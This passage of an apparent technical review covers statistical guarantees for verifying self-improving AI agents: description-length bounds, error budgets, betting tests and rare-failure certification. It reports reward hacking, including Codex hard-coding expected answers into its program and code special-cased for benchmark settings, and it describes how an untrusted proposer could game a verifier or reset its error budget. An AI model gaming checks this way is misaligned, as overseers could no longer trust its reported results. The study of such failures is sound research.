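Suppose the verifier fixes in advance a limit of T submissions and K improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. With the training data and the explorer's random choices fixed, the model behind the j-th improvement depends only on which submissions produced the first j improvements. One of them is the first submission, and the other j − 1 are among the remaining T − 1. The number of possibilities is at most

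N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1).

Each possibility corresponds to one model that does not depend on the validation data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The verifier gives each improvement an equal share δ/K of the error allowance and divides that share among its N_j possible models. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model h_j at every improvement satisfies

|R(h_j) − R̂(h_j)| ≤ √( ln(2·N_j·K/δ) / (2n) ).

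Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement, where only one model is possible. At the seventh, about 14 million models are possible, which corresponds to 24 bits, and the margin is 4.7 points. If the verifier had returned exact scores, counting transcripts would give a margin of about 20.5 points for the fiftieth model.

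Intervals for classification can be tighter when accuracy is high. For the last CIFAR-10 model, which has 94% accuracy, the interval extends from 2.5 points below the measured accuracy to 2.0 points above it. Across the five classification data sets, the margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points. The measured gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points and were always smaller than the margins. The intervals hold for all checkpoints at once, so if an early and a late interval do not overlap, the search made real progress.

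With one-bit answers, the explorer did as well on holdout data as with exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight data sets. This is an experimental result, and other agents or tasks might need more feedback. The bound, however, is a theorem and holds for any explorer, however capable, provided that the validation cases are independent draws, the limits are fixed in advance and the agent has no other source of information about the validation data.

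### Gains that did not reproduce

If short prompts can reproduce only general strategies, they should fail when a model's advantage comes from the particular validation examples. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers full access to the validation data and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. They also made overfitting easier on several tasks. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabeled 10% of the training and validation images.

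The explorers trained directly on validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers then tried to match the explorers from 128-token prompts. They fell more than 5% short at all 38 of these checkpoints. They also fell that far short at six of the other 64, and those six were false alarms.

The instruction "train on the validation data" is only a few words long, but it was useless to the reproducer, which did not have the data and could not replace it with a 128-token prompt. Withholding the data is the right way to test a description, because an Occam bound also requires a decoder that is independent of the sample.

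However, the exploits were blatant and the thresholds were wide. Choosing the luckiest of many similar models might inflate a score by two or three points, which would usually go unnoticed. The stress test shows that failure to reproduce a score is a good warning sign of gross overfitting, but a score that is reproduced may still be inaccurate.

### Why some searches overfit

The results of other long searches have also held up well on test data. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six AI research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, for 324 runs of 100 steps each. The agents saw only validation results. On a scale where 1 is the full range of a task's metric, the average difference between validation and test improvements was 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent. The average test improvement was 0.13 to 0.19, so most of the gains were real.

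In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), the held-out score rose at every recorded stage of an evolutionary search for better agents, going from 0.05 to 0.47 on a benchmark for finding scientific papers. This rules out overfitting that lowers real performance, but a reported score can be much too high even while real performance improves.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that validation scores overstated the gains from GEPA, a program that optimizes prompts. On a question-classification task with 16 validation questions, the validation score suggested a gain of 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2. On a task with banking questions, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2.

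Hu and Tang also ran a preregistered study in which small language models rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model proposed four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

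These searches overfit because they had too few test cases, not because their results were long. In each round, the loop kept one of four rewrites or none, so there were five possible outcomes. The failure examples shown to the model came from a separate pool. At most 46 bits about the test questions could therefore influence the final instruction, about a ninth of the lowest estimate for ResNet-152. The table compares the searches using the one-sided Hoeffding inequality with δ = 0.05, applied only to the final candidate.

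| Search | Bits | Test cases | Bits per 1,000 cases | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit Ladder, seventh improvement | 24 | 5,000 | 5 | 4.4 points |
| ResNet-152, shortest recipe | 426 | 50,000 | 9 | 5.5 points |
| Self-rewritten instructions | 46 | 256 | 181 | 26.2 points |
| Self-rewritten instructions | 46 | 16 | 2,900 | Vacuous |

A verifier that applied the bound would have found the scores from 16 questions unreliable, because even a single instruction written in advance would have had a margin of 31 points.

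Sometimes the result of a search does contain many bits about the test. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that recognizes Quran verses in speech transcripts. The agents optimized their score on 258 recordings, and the failure reports included the expected answers. In all three of its runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its program. Claude Code never did this. Naming one of the Quran's 6,236 verses takes about 13 bits, so 41 verses take about 520, or two bits per recording. An Occam bound would count all of these bits in the program's description length.

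Askarbekuly and colleagues then hid 107 of the recordings, removed the expected answers from the reports, told the agents about the hidden set and isolated the runs from each other. Codex stopped hard-coding verses. Its software also recognized and separated verses in the hidden recordings better than Claude Code's, with an average error score of 0.085 against 0.121. Because they made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

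A short description helps only if the test cases are a random sample of later use. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, language models sped up programs for graphics chips on a few measured settings. Of the 53 programs that got faster, 16 did not keep the gain on a deliberately different setting. One program had a fast path for d = 2, the value in every measured setting. It ran 8.1 times as fast as the original there, but 0.9 times as fast when d was 3. Checking whether d equals 2 takes very few bits, and no penalty for description length corrects for a poor choice of settings.

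Unreliable measurement can also look like overfitting. Earlier studies reported that research agents' test results peak and then decline during long searches. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the decline with agents that chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. Their average percentile rank among human competitors was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When a hidden evaluator scored every candidate on the same fixed data, the rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Choosing the final candidate on data not used in the search made little further difference.

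Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to noisy evaluation rather than memorized data. Either cause can make the winner's score too high, but a verifier can reduce evaluation noise without new data by scoring every candidate in the same way. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) report that when an agent worked in one long session, the submission it chose ranked on average 1.9 percentile points below its best one. With separate sessions that shared no information, the gap was 6.8 points. They suggest that the gap was smaller in the long session because the agent kept using the same validation procedure.

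## Confirming proposals on fresh data under an error budget

The penalties so far account for the ways in which test data could have influenced a candidate. A verifier can avoid them by freezing the candidate before testing it on data that had no influence on the search. The verifier then has to correct only for the number of such tests it runs, regardless of the size of the search.

### Freezing the candidate

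Wu and colleagues organize self-improvement this way in their Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's design with tests. The version currently in use is the incumbent, and each round has five steps:

1. The proposer searches however it likes on development data and picks one candidate.
2. The verifier freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
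3. Before anyone sees the new data, the verifier reserves an error allowance α_k for this attempt, where k counts the confirmation attempts so far.
4. The verifier runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same fresh cases. If the candidate passes a test at level α_k, it becomes the new incumbent.
5. The verifier records the attempt. It does not refund the allowance, even if the candidate failed or a crash interrupted the test.

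A proposer that screens a million candidates on development data and submits one has used one attempt. After the test, the verifier can give the proposer the used cases and all their answers, because no later test will need them. The proposer must have no access to the scoring code, the unused data or the record of attempts. If it could reset k to 1, for instance by restarting the program, it could use the same error allowance many times.

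### Dividing the budget

Nobody knows in advance how many attempts a long search will make, so the allowances must have a finite sum however many there are. One suitable schedule is

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)),

which gives half of δ to the first attempt, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third.

A false acceptance here means accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. Given everything that happened before the k-th test, the candidate is fixed and the data are fresh, so the chance of a false acceptance at that attempt is at most α_k. By the union bound, the chance of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the allowances. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), almost everything in that sum cancels, and the first K allowances add up to

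δ · (1 − 1/(K + 1)) < δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is a real improvement, and the incumbent's true score never falls as long as the scoring rule and the source of cases stay the same. The attempts need not be independent, and each candidate may depend on all earlier results. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses the same argument for a system that repeatedly renews its certificates, and notes that the argument also covers attempts the system discards.

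Other schedules work too. If the verifier can set a limit of K attempts, it can give each one δ/K. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives the k-th attempt an allowance proportional to 1/(k·ln²(k + 1)), which falls more slowly as k grows. The constant of proportionality matters because, as Sengupta notes, one obvious choice would use 1.69 times the error budget.

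### What each attempt costs

Each fresh case gives the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, a number between −1 and 1. That range is twice as wide as for a single score, so the Hoeffding margin doubles to √(2 ln(1/α_k)/n). The candidate passes if its average advantage exceeds this margin. If its true advantage is μ and the verifier accepts a chance β of missing it, Wu and colleagues show that a sufficient sample size is

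n > (2/μ²) · ( √ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β) )².

The table uses μ = 0.05, β = 0.1 (a power of 90%) and δ = 0.05. The last column is for an exact test that counts only the cases where one program is right and the other wrong. Its figures come from a normal approximation and assume that this happens in 20% of cases.

| Attempt | Allowance α_k | Cases, Hoeffding | Cases, counting disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
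| 1 | 0.025 | 9,500 | 840 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 14,700 | 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 39,800 | 6,100 |

A single test at the 5% level would need about 8,400 cases by the Hoeffding formula. Correcting for all earlier attempts multiplies this by less than five, even at the millionth attempt. Sengupta's schedule would need 15,400 cases at attempt 10 and 32,200 at attempt one million.

The larger demand for data comes from giving every attempt its own sample. By the Hoeffding formula, the first ten attempts take 129,000 cases in total, and the first million take about 38 billion. Confirming a small gain also takes more data, because the sample size grows as 1/μ². A gain of one point instead of five requires 25 times as many cases, or about 368,000 at the tenth attempt.

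### Tests that can stop early

The sample sizes above must be fixed in advance, because a verifier that checked the margin after every case and stopped at the first success would give a worthless candidate many chances to pass. Anytime-valid tests allow checking after every case.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a test for accepting a candidate program as a betting game. The verifier starts with a wealth of 1 and skips every case where the candidate and the program it is compared with are both right or both wrong. On each remaining case, it bets half its wealth that the candidate was right. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The verifier accepts the candidate if its wealth ever reaches 1/α.

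If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the verifier's expected wealth never exceeds 1. This remains true if the verifier stops betting once its wealth reaches a target of 1/α. Since it then keeps at least 1/α whenever it reaches the target, the chance of reaching it is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. With the allowances above, the target is 40 at the first attempt and 2,200 at the tenth. A candidate that wins every bet from the start would need 10 wins to reach the first target, 19 to reach the second and 76 to reach the target at the millionth attempt.

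The size of the bet does not affect the test's validity, but a poor choice can leave it with little power. In the example with 20% disagreement and a true gain of 5 points, the candidate wins 62.5% of the disagreements. A bettor who always bets half their wealth needs to win more than 63.1% for that wealth to grow in the long run, so this test would often miss the improvement. Betting a quarter would work. Wu and colleagues avoid choosing a single size by splitting the initial wealth among several bettors and using their combined wealth.

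In ZayxShawn's experiments, a separate language model proposed changes to the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models, and each change was tested on the same 40 questions. In one set-up with no large improvement to find, keeping every change that raised the score meant accepting 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these did not help on a separate set of questions. The betting test accepted almost nothing, but it allowed a 5% error for every candidate and reused the 40 questions, so it had no guarantee for a whole run, as ZayxShawn acknowledges.

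### Experiments with the Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues first published their design in October 2025, and a 2026 revision tests it in cases where the true effect of each change is known. In one workload, a program approximates 36 integrals, and the proposer changes how finely the program divides the interval. Each run has 40 rounds. Screening compares the candidate with the incumbent on eight randomly drawn problems, and confirmation draws up to 1,024 more.

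With screening alone, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With confirmation under the error budget, no run did, so the true rate is below about 0.19% with 95% confidence. The final success rate also rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but confirmation used 8.9 times as many evaluations.

This is good evidence for confirming candidates on fresh data, but not for using an error budget, because confirming every candidate at a fixed 5% level also produced no false acceptances and took fewer evaluations. When the required precision was ten times as strict, even screening alone produced no errors.

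The error budget reduced false acceptances in four synthetic settings where candidates could be good, useless or harmful. With the budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% at a fixed 5% level. But the final score was lower in all four settings, and reaching it took more data. The score was about 4% lower when the largest possible gain per change was 0.25, and about three quarters lower when it was 0.10, because the verifier then rejected most of the good changes. Almost all the false acceptances that the budget prevented were of changes with no effect. Even at the fixed level, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

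To explain the rejections, Wu and colleagues calculated the chance that a true gain of 0.10 passes when each test can use at most 512 cases.

| Error level | Betting test they used | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every attempt | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Budget, attempt 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Budget, attempt 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Budget, attempt 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Budget, attempt 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

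A better test would help a great deal in the early attempts. By the fortieth attempt, no test could reliably detect this gain with 512 cases, so the verifier would need a larger sample.

Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-category version of ImageNet. In each round, the proposer continued training with three different learning rates and submitted the best result. Each confirmation drew 25,000 images at random from a pool of about 50,000. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws where the incumbent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the incumbent was right, so the verifier accepted it. The second candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but its corresponding counts on the confirmation draws were 401 and 405, so the verifier rejected it. On 12,804 separate images, the accepted model scored 12 points higher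 than the original, and the rejected one scored only 0.04 points higher than its parent.

This run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to estimate its error rate well. Both attempts also drew from the same pool, so the guarantee covers average accuracy on that pool and not on new images. A proposer that learned the pool's answers could validly pass such a test and still fail in use.

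### Advertising policies and medical software

The statistical tools are older than self-improving agents. In 2015 Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which offer to show a customer. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) explains that the user sets a minimum performance and a limit δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ. If no policy passes, the algorithm can report that it found no solution.

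The test uses records of an old policy's decisions, so nobody has to deploy the new policy to evaluate it. If the new policy would choose a recorded action twice as often as the old one did, the outcome of that action counts double. The main difficulty, as *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) explains, is that a few records can get very large weights and make the estimate unreliable. Thomas and colleagues also tried Student's t-test, whose assumptions may be false here, and called policies that pass it "semi-safe". Their method can run repeatedly, but bounding the chance of an error over the whole series requires a shared budget rather than a separate δ for each run.

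The closest predecessor comes from medical regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration had traditionally approved only software that stays fixed, but in 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update machine learning products under rules agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) designed such rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They let the manufacturer propose any change, even a harmful one, and note that companies have sometimes changed products only to extend patents or hinder competitors. Each test uses only patient data collected for monitoring during the process, so the data are fresh.

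Feng and colleagues' main concern is "bio-creep", a gradual decline over many approved updates. Suppose an update is acceptable if it improves one measure of accuracy and lowers the others by at most 1 point. Ten acceptable updates could lower the share of sick patients that the software detects by up to 10 points. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies, such as testing each update against the current version at a fixed error level. Feng and colleagues limited it by also controlling errors across updates and comparing new versions with earlier approved ones. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng's group had already noticed that approvals become harder as the error allowance runs down.

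A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such guarantees require the data to come from the same distribution throughout. A hospital's patients change, so even unused data from last year may no longer represent them.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

Feng and colleagues also considered limiting the proportion of bad approvals instead of the chance of making any. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, apply this idea to agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. In their experiments, they aimed to have at most 30% of accepted updates, on average, lower the true score by 10 points or more. Under this target, each acceptance allows more errors, so the error level can rise again. After nine acceptances, the same share of the budget gives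 an error level ten times as high as at the start.

The experiments used three benchmarks and two language models, with 200 validation examples per benchmark. The new method raised scores by 24.8 points on average, compared with 23.6 points for accepting every update that had a higher validation score. Of the updates accepted by that simpler rule, 45.6% were not real improvements, compared with 2.8% for the new method. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's test accepted only three updates in all their runs.

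This guarantee is too weak for an untrusted proposer. The proposer could submit nine tiny but real improvements followed by one disastrous change, and only 10% of the accepted updates would be bad. The proof also assumes a limit on how much reusing validation examples inflates scores, and Gao and colleagues have no method for determining that limit from data. A proposer that tries to exploit the examples could exceed that limit.

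### A performance ceiling for agents

An agent may also improve on average while breaking tasks it used to solve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a rule that checks failed and solved tasks separately. The gain on tasks the agent currently fails must be large enough, and the average change on tasks it currently solves, in either direction, must be at most c. In the worst case, all of that change is a loss, so if the agent fails a share Z of tasks, the gain on failed tasks must exceed (1 − Z)·c plus an allowance ε for estimation error.

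This requirement creates a ceiling. An agent with average score J can gain at most 1 − J, so the rule can accept an improvement only while

J < 1 − (1 − Z)·c − ε.

For tasks that are either solved or failed, Z is 1 − J. With c = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the agent cannot get an update accepted once it solves 93.3% of tasks, even if the update breaks nothing.

This ceiling comes from the rule itself, and Cai and colleagues give a second rule that can accept improvements above it. The second rule measures how much each candidate loses on solved tasks and subtracts that amount instead of the worst case. But as the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains shrink and take more data to detect. If the gap to a perfect score is u and the failure rate is fixed, any reliable rule needs at least Z/(10u) runs of the candidate on average in the worst case. This is only two runs for Z = 0.2 and u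 = 0.01, so the bound is useful for showing how the number of runs grows as u shrinks, not for estimating the number needed. The design used by Cai and colleagues has sample sizes that grow roughly as 1/u².

Cai and colleagues also prove that the gains add up over many updates if the error allowances of all steps stay within a total budget. The verifier must collect new reference data after each accepted update, because the update changes which tasks the agent fails.

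An agent's updates can change which tasks it meets. Sengupta builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and subtracts a correction for that change from the estimated gain. The test uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once, so the verifier can check it after every round. The combination has not been proved to remain safe when the agent generates its own data. Sengupta left this test out of the live coding experiments because it took too long, so those experiments provide no evidence about it.

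### When fresh data run out

By the Hoeffding formula, one million labeled cases last for 59 attempts with the schedule and gain in the first table. Products with many users may generate new cases faster than the attempts use them up, but someone still has to label them. ZayxShawn objects that a self-improving agent rarely has a steady supply of fresh data.

The verifier can then reuse one sample and reveal only its decisions, as in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. If each round has one candidate, the allowance at round k after p acceptances is

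δ / ( k(k + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(k − 1, p) ).

At the 1,000th round, with ten acceptances so far, the formula for a 5-point gain requires about 83,000 cases, and the same cases serve all 1,000 rounds. Fresh confirmation would take about 23 million. Once the sample has influenced the search, the 90% power is no longer guaranteed, but the limit on false acceptance still holds. Reuse needs far less data in a long search with few successes, because the size of a reused sample depends mostly on the number of acceptances, while the total amount of fresh data grows with the number of attempts.

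In the paper's experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the tests reused the same 2,000 cases. Over 30 runs, always taking the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false acceptances and an average gain of 7.0 points. The new method had the same gain with no false acceptances. Dividing the 5% error budget equally among all 1,600 possible tests also avoided false acceptances, but the gain was only 2.4 points. The new method gave its first test a share 25 times as large, which helped it accept large early improvements.

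Fresh data remain the better choice when the proposer needs detailed feedback, because a reused sample must stay hidden throughout the search.

### When the expected number of acceptances is finite

A verifier with unlimited fresh data can still stop accepting improvements if it never increases the sample size. Wu and colleagues prove this by comparing each good candidate with an imaginary worthless one. Suppose that no possible test result is more than C times as likely for the good candidate as for the worthless one. The test accepts the worthless candidate with probability at most α_k, so it accepts the good one with probability at most C·α_k. Adding over all attempts gives

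expected number of acceptances ≤ C·δ,

even if the search continues forever and every candidate is an improvement.

If each test has at most N cases and the candidate either wins or loses each one, C is at most (1 + g)^N for candidates with a true gain of at most g. With N = 512, g = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the verifier accepts at most about eight improvements on average over its lifetime. For larger gains the bound is too loose to be useful. Without a limit on the gain, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², and the bound on the average number of acceptances has 153 digits.

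The theorem does not apply if the sample size keeps growing, because C then has no fixed limit. If the gains stay the same size, growing the sample in proportion to the logarithm of the attempt number is enough to maintain the power. If the gains shrink, the sample must also grow in proportion to the inverse square of the gain. Starting a new error budget would make tests easier to pass again but would weaken the guarantee, because ten successive budgets of 5% allow up to a 50% total chance of false acceptance.

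## What the penalties cannot cover when the proposer is powerful

The penalties correct only for using the test sample to choose a candidate. A powerful proposer can also get past a verifier in other ways, and a larger penalty helps against only some of them.

### Agents that keep extending their reach

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyzes agents that can change what kinds of model they are able to represent. Such an agent makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, which it computes from the data it has. Suppose it sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the data, so an agent whose utility also rewards flexibility will keep raising it. A polynomial of degree m − 1 can match any labels, even random ones, on m different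 numbers. Each proof is correct about utility on the sample, but once the degree reaches m − 1, a perfect fit to a sample of m numbers is no evidence about new cases.

By the main theorem, the agent keeps a distribution-free learning guarantee if and only if the union of all models it could reach under its own rule for accepting changes has finite VC dimension. As in PAC learning, such a guarantee requires one sample size, fixed in advance, that is enough for every distribution of cases.

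If the dimension is finite, the guarantee follows from the ordinary VC bound. If it is infinite, then for every sample size m there are 2m cases that the reachable models can label in every possible way. If the correct labels are chosen by coin tosses and the sample is drawn uniformly from these cases, some reachable model is always perfect, but the sample covers at most half of them and contains no information about the other labels. Any learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its expected true risk is at least 25%. This holds for every m, so no fixed sample size is enough.

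Limiting each class of models the agent passes through does not solve the problem. A class that contains only one lookup table has VC dimension 0, but the union of all such classes has infinite VC dimension.

### Guarantees for the candidate actually chosen

Occam bounds give guarantees for the class of all Python programs, even though that class has infinite VC dimension and is therefore not PAC learnable. This is possible because the guarantees are weaker than PAC learnability. The required sample size depends on the length of the selected program, and the verifier may reject every candidate.

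In the example with random labels, suppose there are 4,000 possible cases and a sample of 2,000. A table of all 4,000 answers takes 4,000 bits, so even a perfect score on the sample gives an error bound of 75%, and the verifier rejects the table. Learning has failed, as the theorem implies, but the verifier has accepted nothing bad. If the labels instead follow a 20-bit rule and the proposer finds it, a perfect score gives an error bound of 0.8%.

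No finite penalty is large enough if it has to be the same for every reachable model. Unequal penalties work, and so does freezing the candidate and testing it on fresh data.

Wang and colleagues propose limiting the agent's reach instead. Their Two-Gate rule accepts only models from a fixed family of limited VC dimension, and only if the validation risk falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the VC margin for the family. Each accepted change then lowers the true risk by at least τ, however often the agent reuses the validation data. The rule can be very strict. For linear classifiers with 10 input variables and 10,000 validation cases, the VC margin was 28 percentage points, so an agent with a risk below 56% could never make a change. The theorem also covers only the worst case. Wang and colleagues note that high-capacity models often generalize well in practice, although no distribution-free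 guarantee covers them.

### One failure in a million

Some failures are so harmful that a verifier must show they almost never happen. By the argument for perfect scores, certifying a failure rate of at most ε for any of M candidates takes about

(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

trials without a failure. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a failure rate of one in a million and δ = 0.05, this is (693 + 3) × 1,000,000, or about 700 million trials. The table compares this with a single candidate fixed in advance and with the millionth attempt under the error budget δ/(k(k + 1)), where each attempt uses fresh trials.

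| What the verifier tests | At most 1 in 100 | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed candidate | 299 | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| The millionth fresh attempt | 3,050 | 30,600 | 31 million |
| Any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates | 69,300 | 696,000 | 696 million |

Testing a single candidate takes three million trials, mainly because of the factor 1/ε, which applies even without any search. Selection multiplies that number by up to 232. A larger penalty would increase it further, and removing the penalty would still leave three million trials.

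Whether these numbers are practical depends on the time and labor each trial takes. If a computer can generate and grade each trial in one minute, three million trials take 5.7 machine-years and 696 million take about 1,320, which a large company could afford. If an expert has to grade each trial, even three million are out of reach. Some requirements are much stricter. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that society has to choose an acceptable failure rate, and gives aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour as an example. Testing one fixed design to that standard would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

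*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test without failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful outputs either at some rate or at half that rate, and none of 520 test prompts produces one. If the higher rate is 1%, this result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. A benchmark of a few hundred prompts can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

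Kaur's remedy is a test that provokes failures. If skilled attackers can get a harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, one failed attack multiplies the odds of safety by 9. Those percentages are hard to know for a new candidate from an untrusted proposer, because the candidate might fail only in response to an attack that nobody tried.

Another way to avoid so many trials is to combine safeguards. If a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each fails at most once in 1,000 cases, both will fail together at most once in a million. Certifying each safeguard takes only about 3,700 failure-free trials, with δ divided between the two. However, this calculation assumes independence, and Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that assumption when both safeguards are language models.

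### Certificates that a verifier rarely issues

A confidence parameter of 5% does not mean that 95% of accepted candidates are good. Suppose a verifier issues a certificate only when its test succeeds. The guarantee limits the probability that it issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong:

P(issued and wrong) ≤ δ.

Withholding a certificate never counts as an error. Someone who relies on a certificate cares about a different probability, which is

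P(wrong | issued) = P(issued and wrong) / P(issued) ≤ δ / P(issued).

With δ = 0.05, at most 10% of certificates are wrong if the verifier issues them half the time, but all of them could be wrong if it issues them 5% of the time or less. For example, a verifier could ignore the data and approve a bad candidate with probability 5%. Its guarantee would still be valid, even though every certificate it issued would be wrong.

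Balaji studied this problem for verifiers that score a language model's written reasoning. A certificate states that at most a target share of the answers scoring above some threshold are wrong. If no threshold passes the test, the verifier accepts nothing. In simulations where the true error rate was known, with δ = 0.10 and 20,000 random samples per setting, at most 0.3% of all samples led to a wrong certificate. But in one setting the verifier issued a certificate for only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. In another setting it issued only two certificates, and both were wrong.

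Most of the wrong certificates missed by a small margin. In the setting with 69%, the target error rate was 11%, and the median true error rate for wrong certificates was about 12%.

Certificates were rare because the samples were small. When δ = 0.10 is divided equally among 20 possible thresholds, certifying an error rate of 10% requires at least 51 accepted answers with no errors. The study had only 67 to 158 labeled problems per model to set the threshold. With real data and a target of three quarters of the model's usual error rate, 15 of 21 combinations of model and score produced a certificate at most 10% of the time. For those 15, the bound δ/P(issued) was at least 1, so every certificate issued could have been wrong.

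Balaji improved on this by testing thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, because the verifier can issue a false certificate only if the first bad threshold in the order passes its test. On average, the verifier issued certificates 28% of the time instead of 10%. At 28%, the bound still allows up to 36% of the issued certificates to be wrong.

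The same problem affects a search whose proposals are mostly bad. Suppose 1% of candidates are good, and the test accepts 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. Then 85% of the accepted candidates are bad. If a larger penalty reduces the acceptance rate for bad candidates to 0.1%, and the test still accepts 90% of good ones, the bad share falls to 10%. By the Hoeffding formula for sample size, this takes about 1.6 times as many cases. But if the proposer never produces a good candidate, every accepted candidate is bad whatever the penalty.

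### Searching for answers that the verifier accepts

A certificate for a deployed verifier can also fail when a search uses that verifier's scores to choose among answers. Suppose the verifier would wrongly accept a fraction q of a model's ordinary answers to a problem. If a proposer draws N answers and submits the one with the highest score, the chance of a wrong acceptance can be as high as

1 − (1 − q)^N ≤ N·q.

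With q = 0.1%, this is 3.2% for 32 draws and 63% for 1,000.

Balaji tested this with two 4-billion-parameter language models. He set thresholds using ordinary answers, then applied them to the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers per problem. The two main scores came from the model's token probabilities ("confidence") and a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations (a "probe"). The table shows the error rate among accepted answers as a multiple of the target.

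| Model and score | One answer | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In each of these cases, the error rate still exceeded its target in fewer than 10% of all trials, because the verifier usually accepted nothing. Someone who counted only how often the guarantee failed would have missed the problem.

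A valid correction is to set the threshold using answers selected by the same best-of-32 search. The verifier then accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where selection had not raised the error, the accepted share rose from 9% to 22% because picking the best of 32 had made the model more accurate.

A larger penalty can cover a known number of draws, but it soon requires a very large number of test answers. To keep the chance of wrong acceptance below 5% after a million draws, q must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. Confirming that q is this low takes about 60 million ordinary answers without a wrong acceptance. If the proposer optimizes the score directly, no value of N describes the search, and it may find any wrong answer that the verifier would accept. A sound proof checker avoids the problem because no such answer exists. Any other verifier is safer if the proposer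 cannot see its scores.

### Conditions that change after acceptance

The bounds apply only to the distribution that supplied the test cases. Balaji also took thresholds set on grade-school mathematics problems and applied them to other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded its target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than assumed when setting the target, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. In the median case, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the model's ordinary error rate on the new task, so filtering with the verifier barely reduced errors.

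A verifier can allow for a change of known size. If the total variation distance between the test distribution and the deployment distribution is η, no candidate's true risk differs between them by more than η. Cai and colleagues apply this to a series of updates. If accepted update k has a guaranteed gain Δ_k, and the distribution moves by at most η_k in each round, the total gain is at least

ΣΔ_k − Ση_k.

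The verifier has to subtract the drift in every round, even when it accepts no update. If it accepts ten updates worth 2 points each over 20 rounds, and the drift is 1 point per round, the guaranteed gain is zero.
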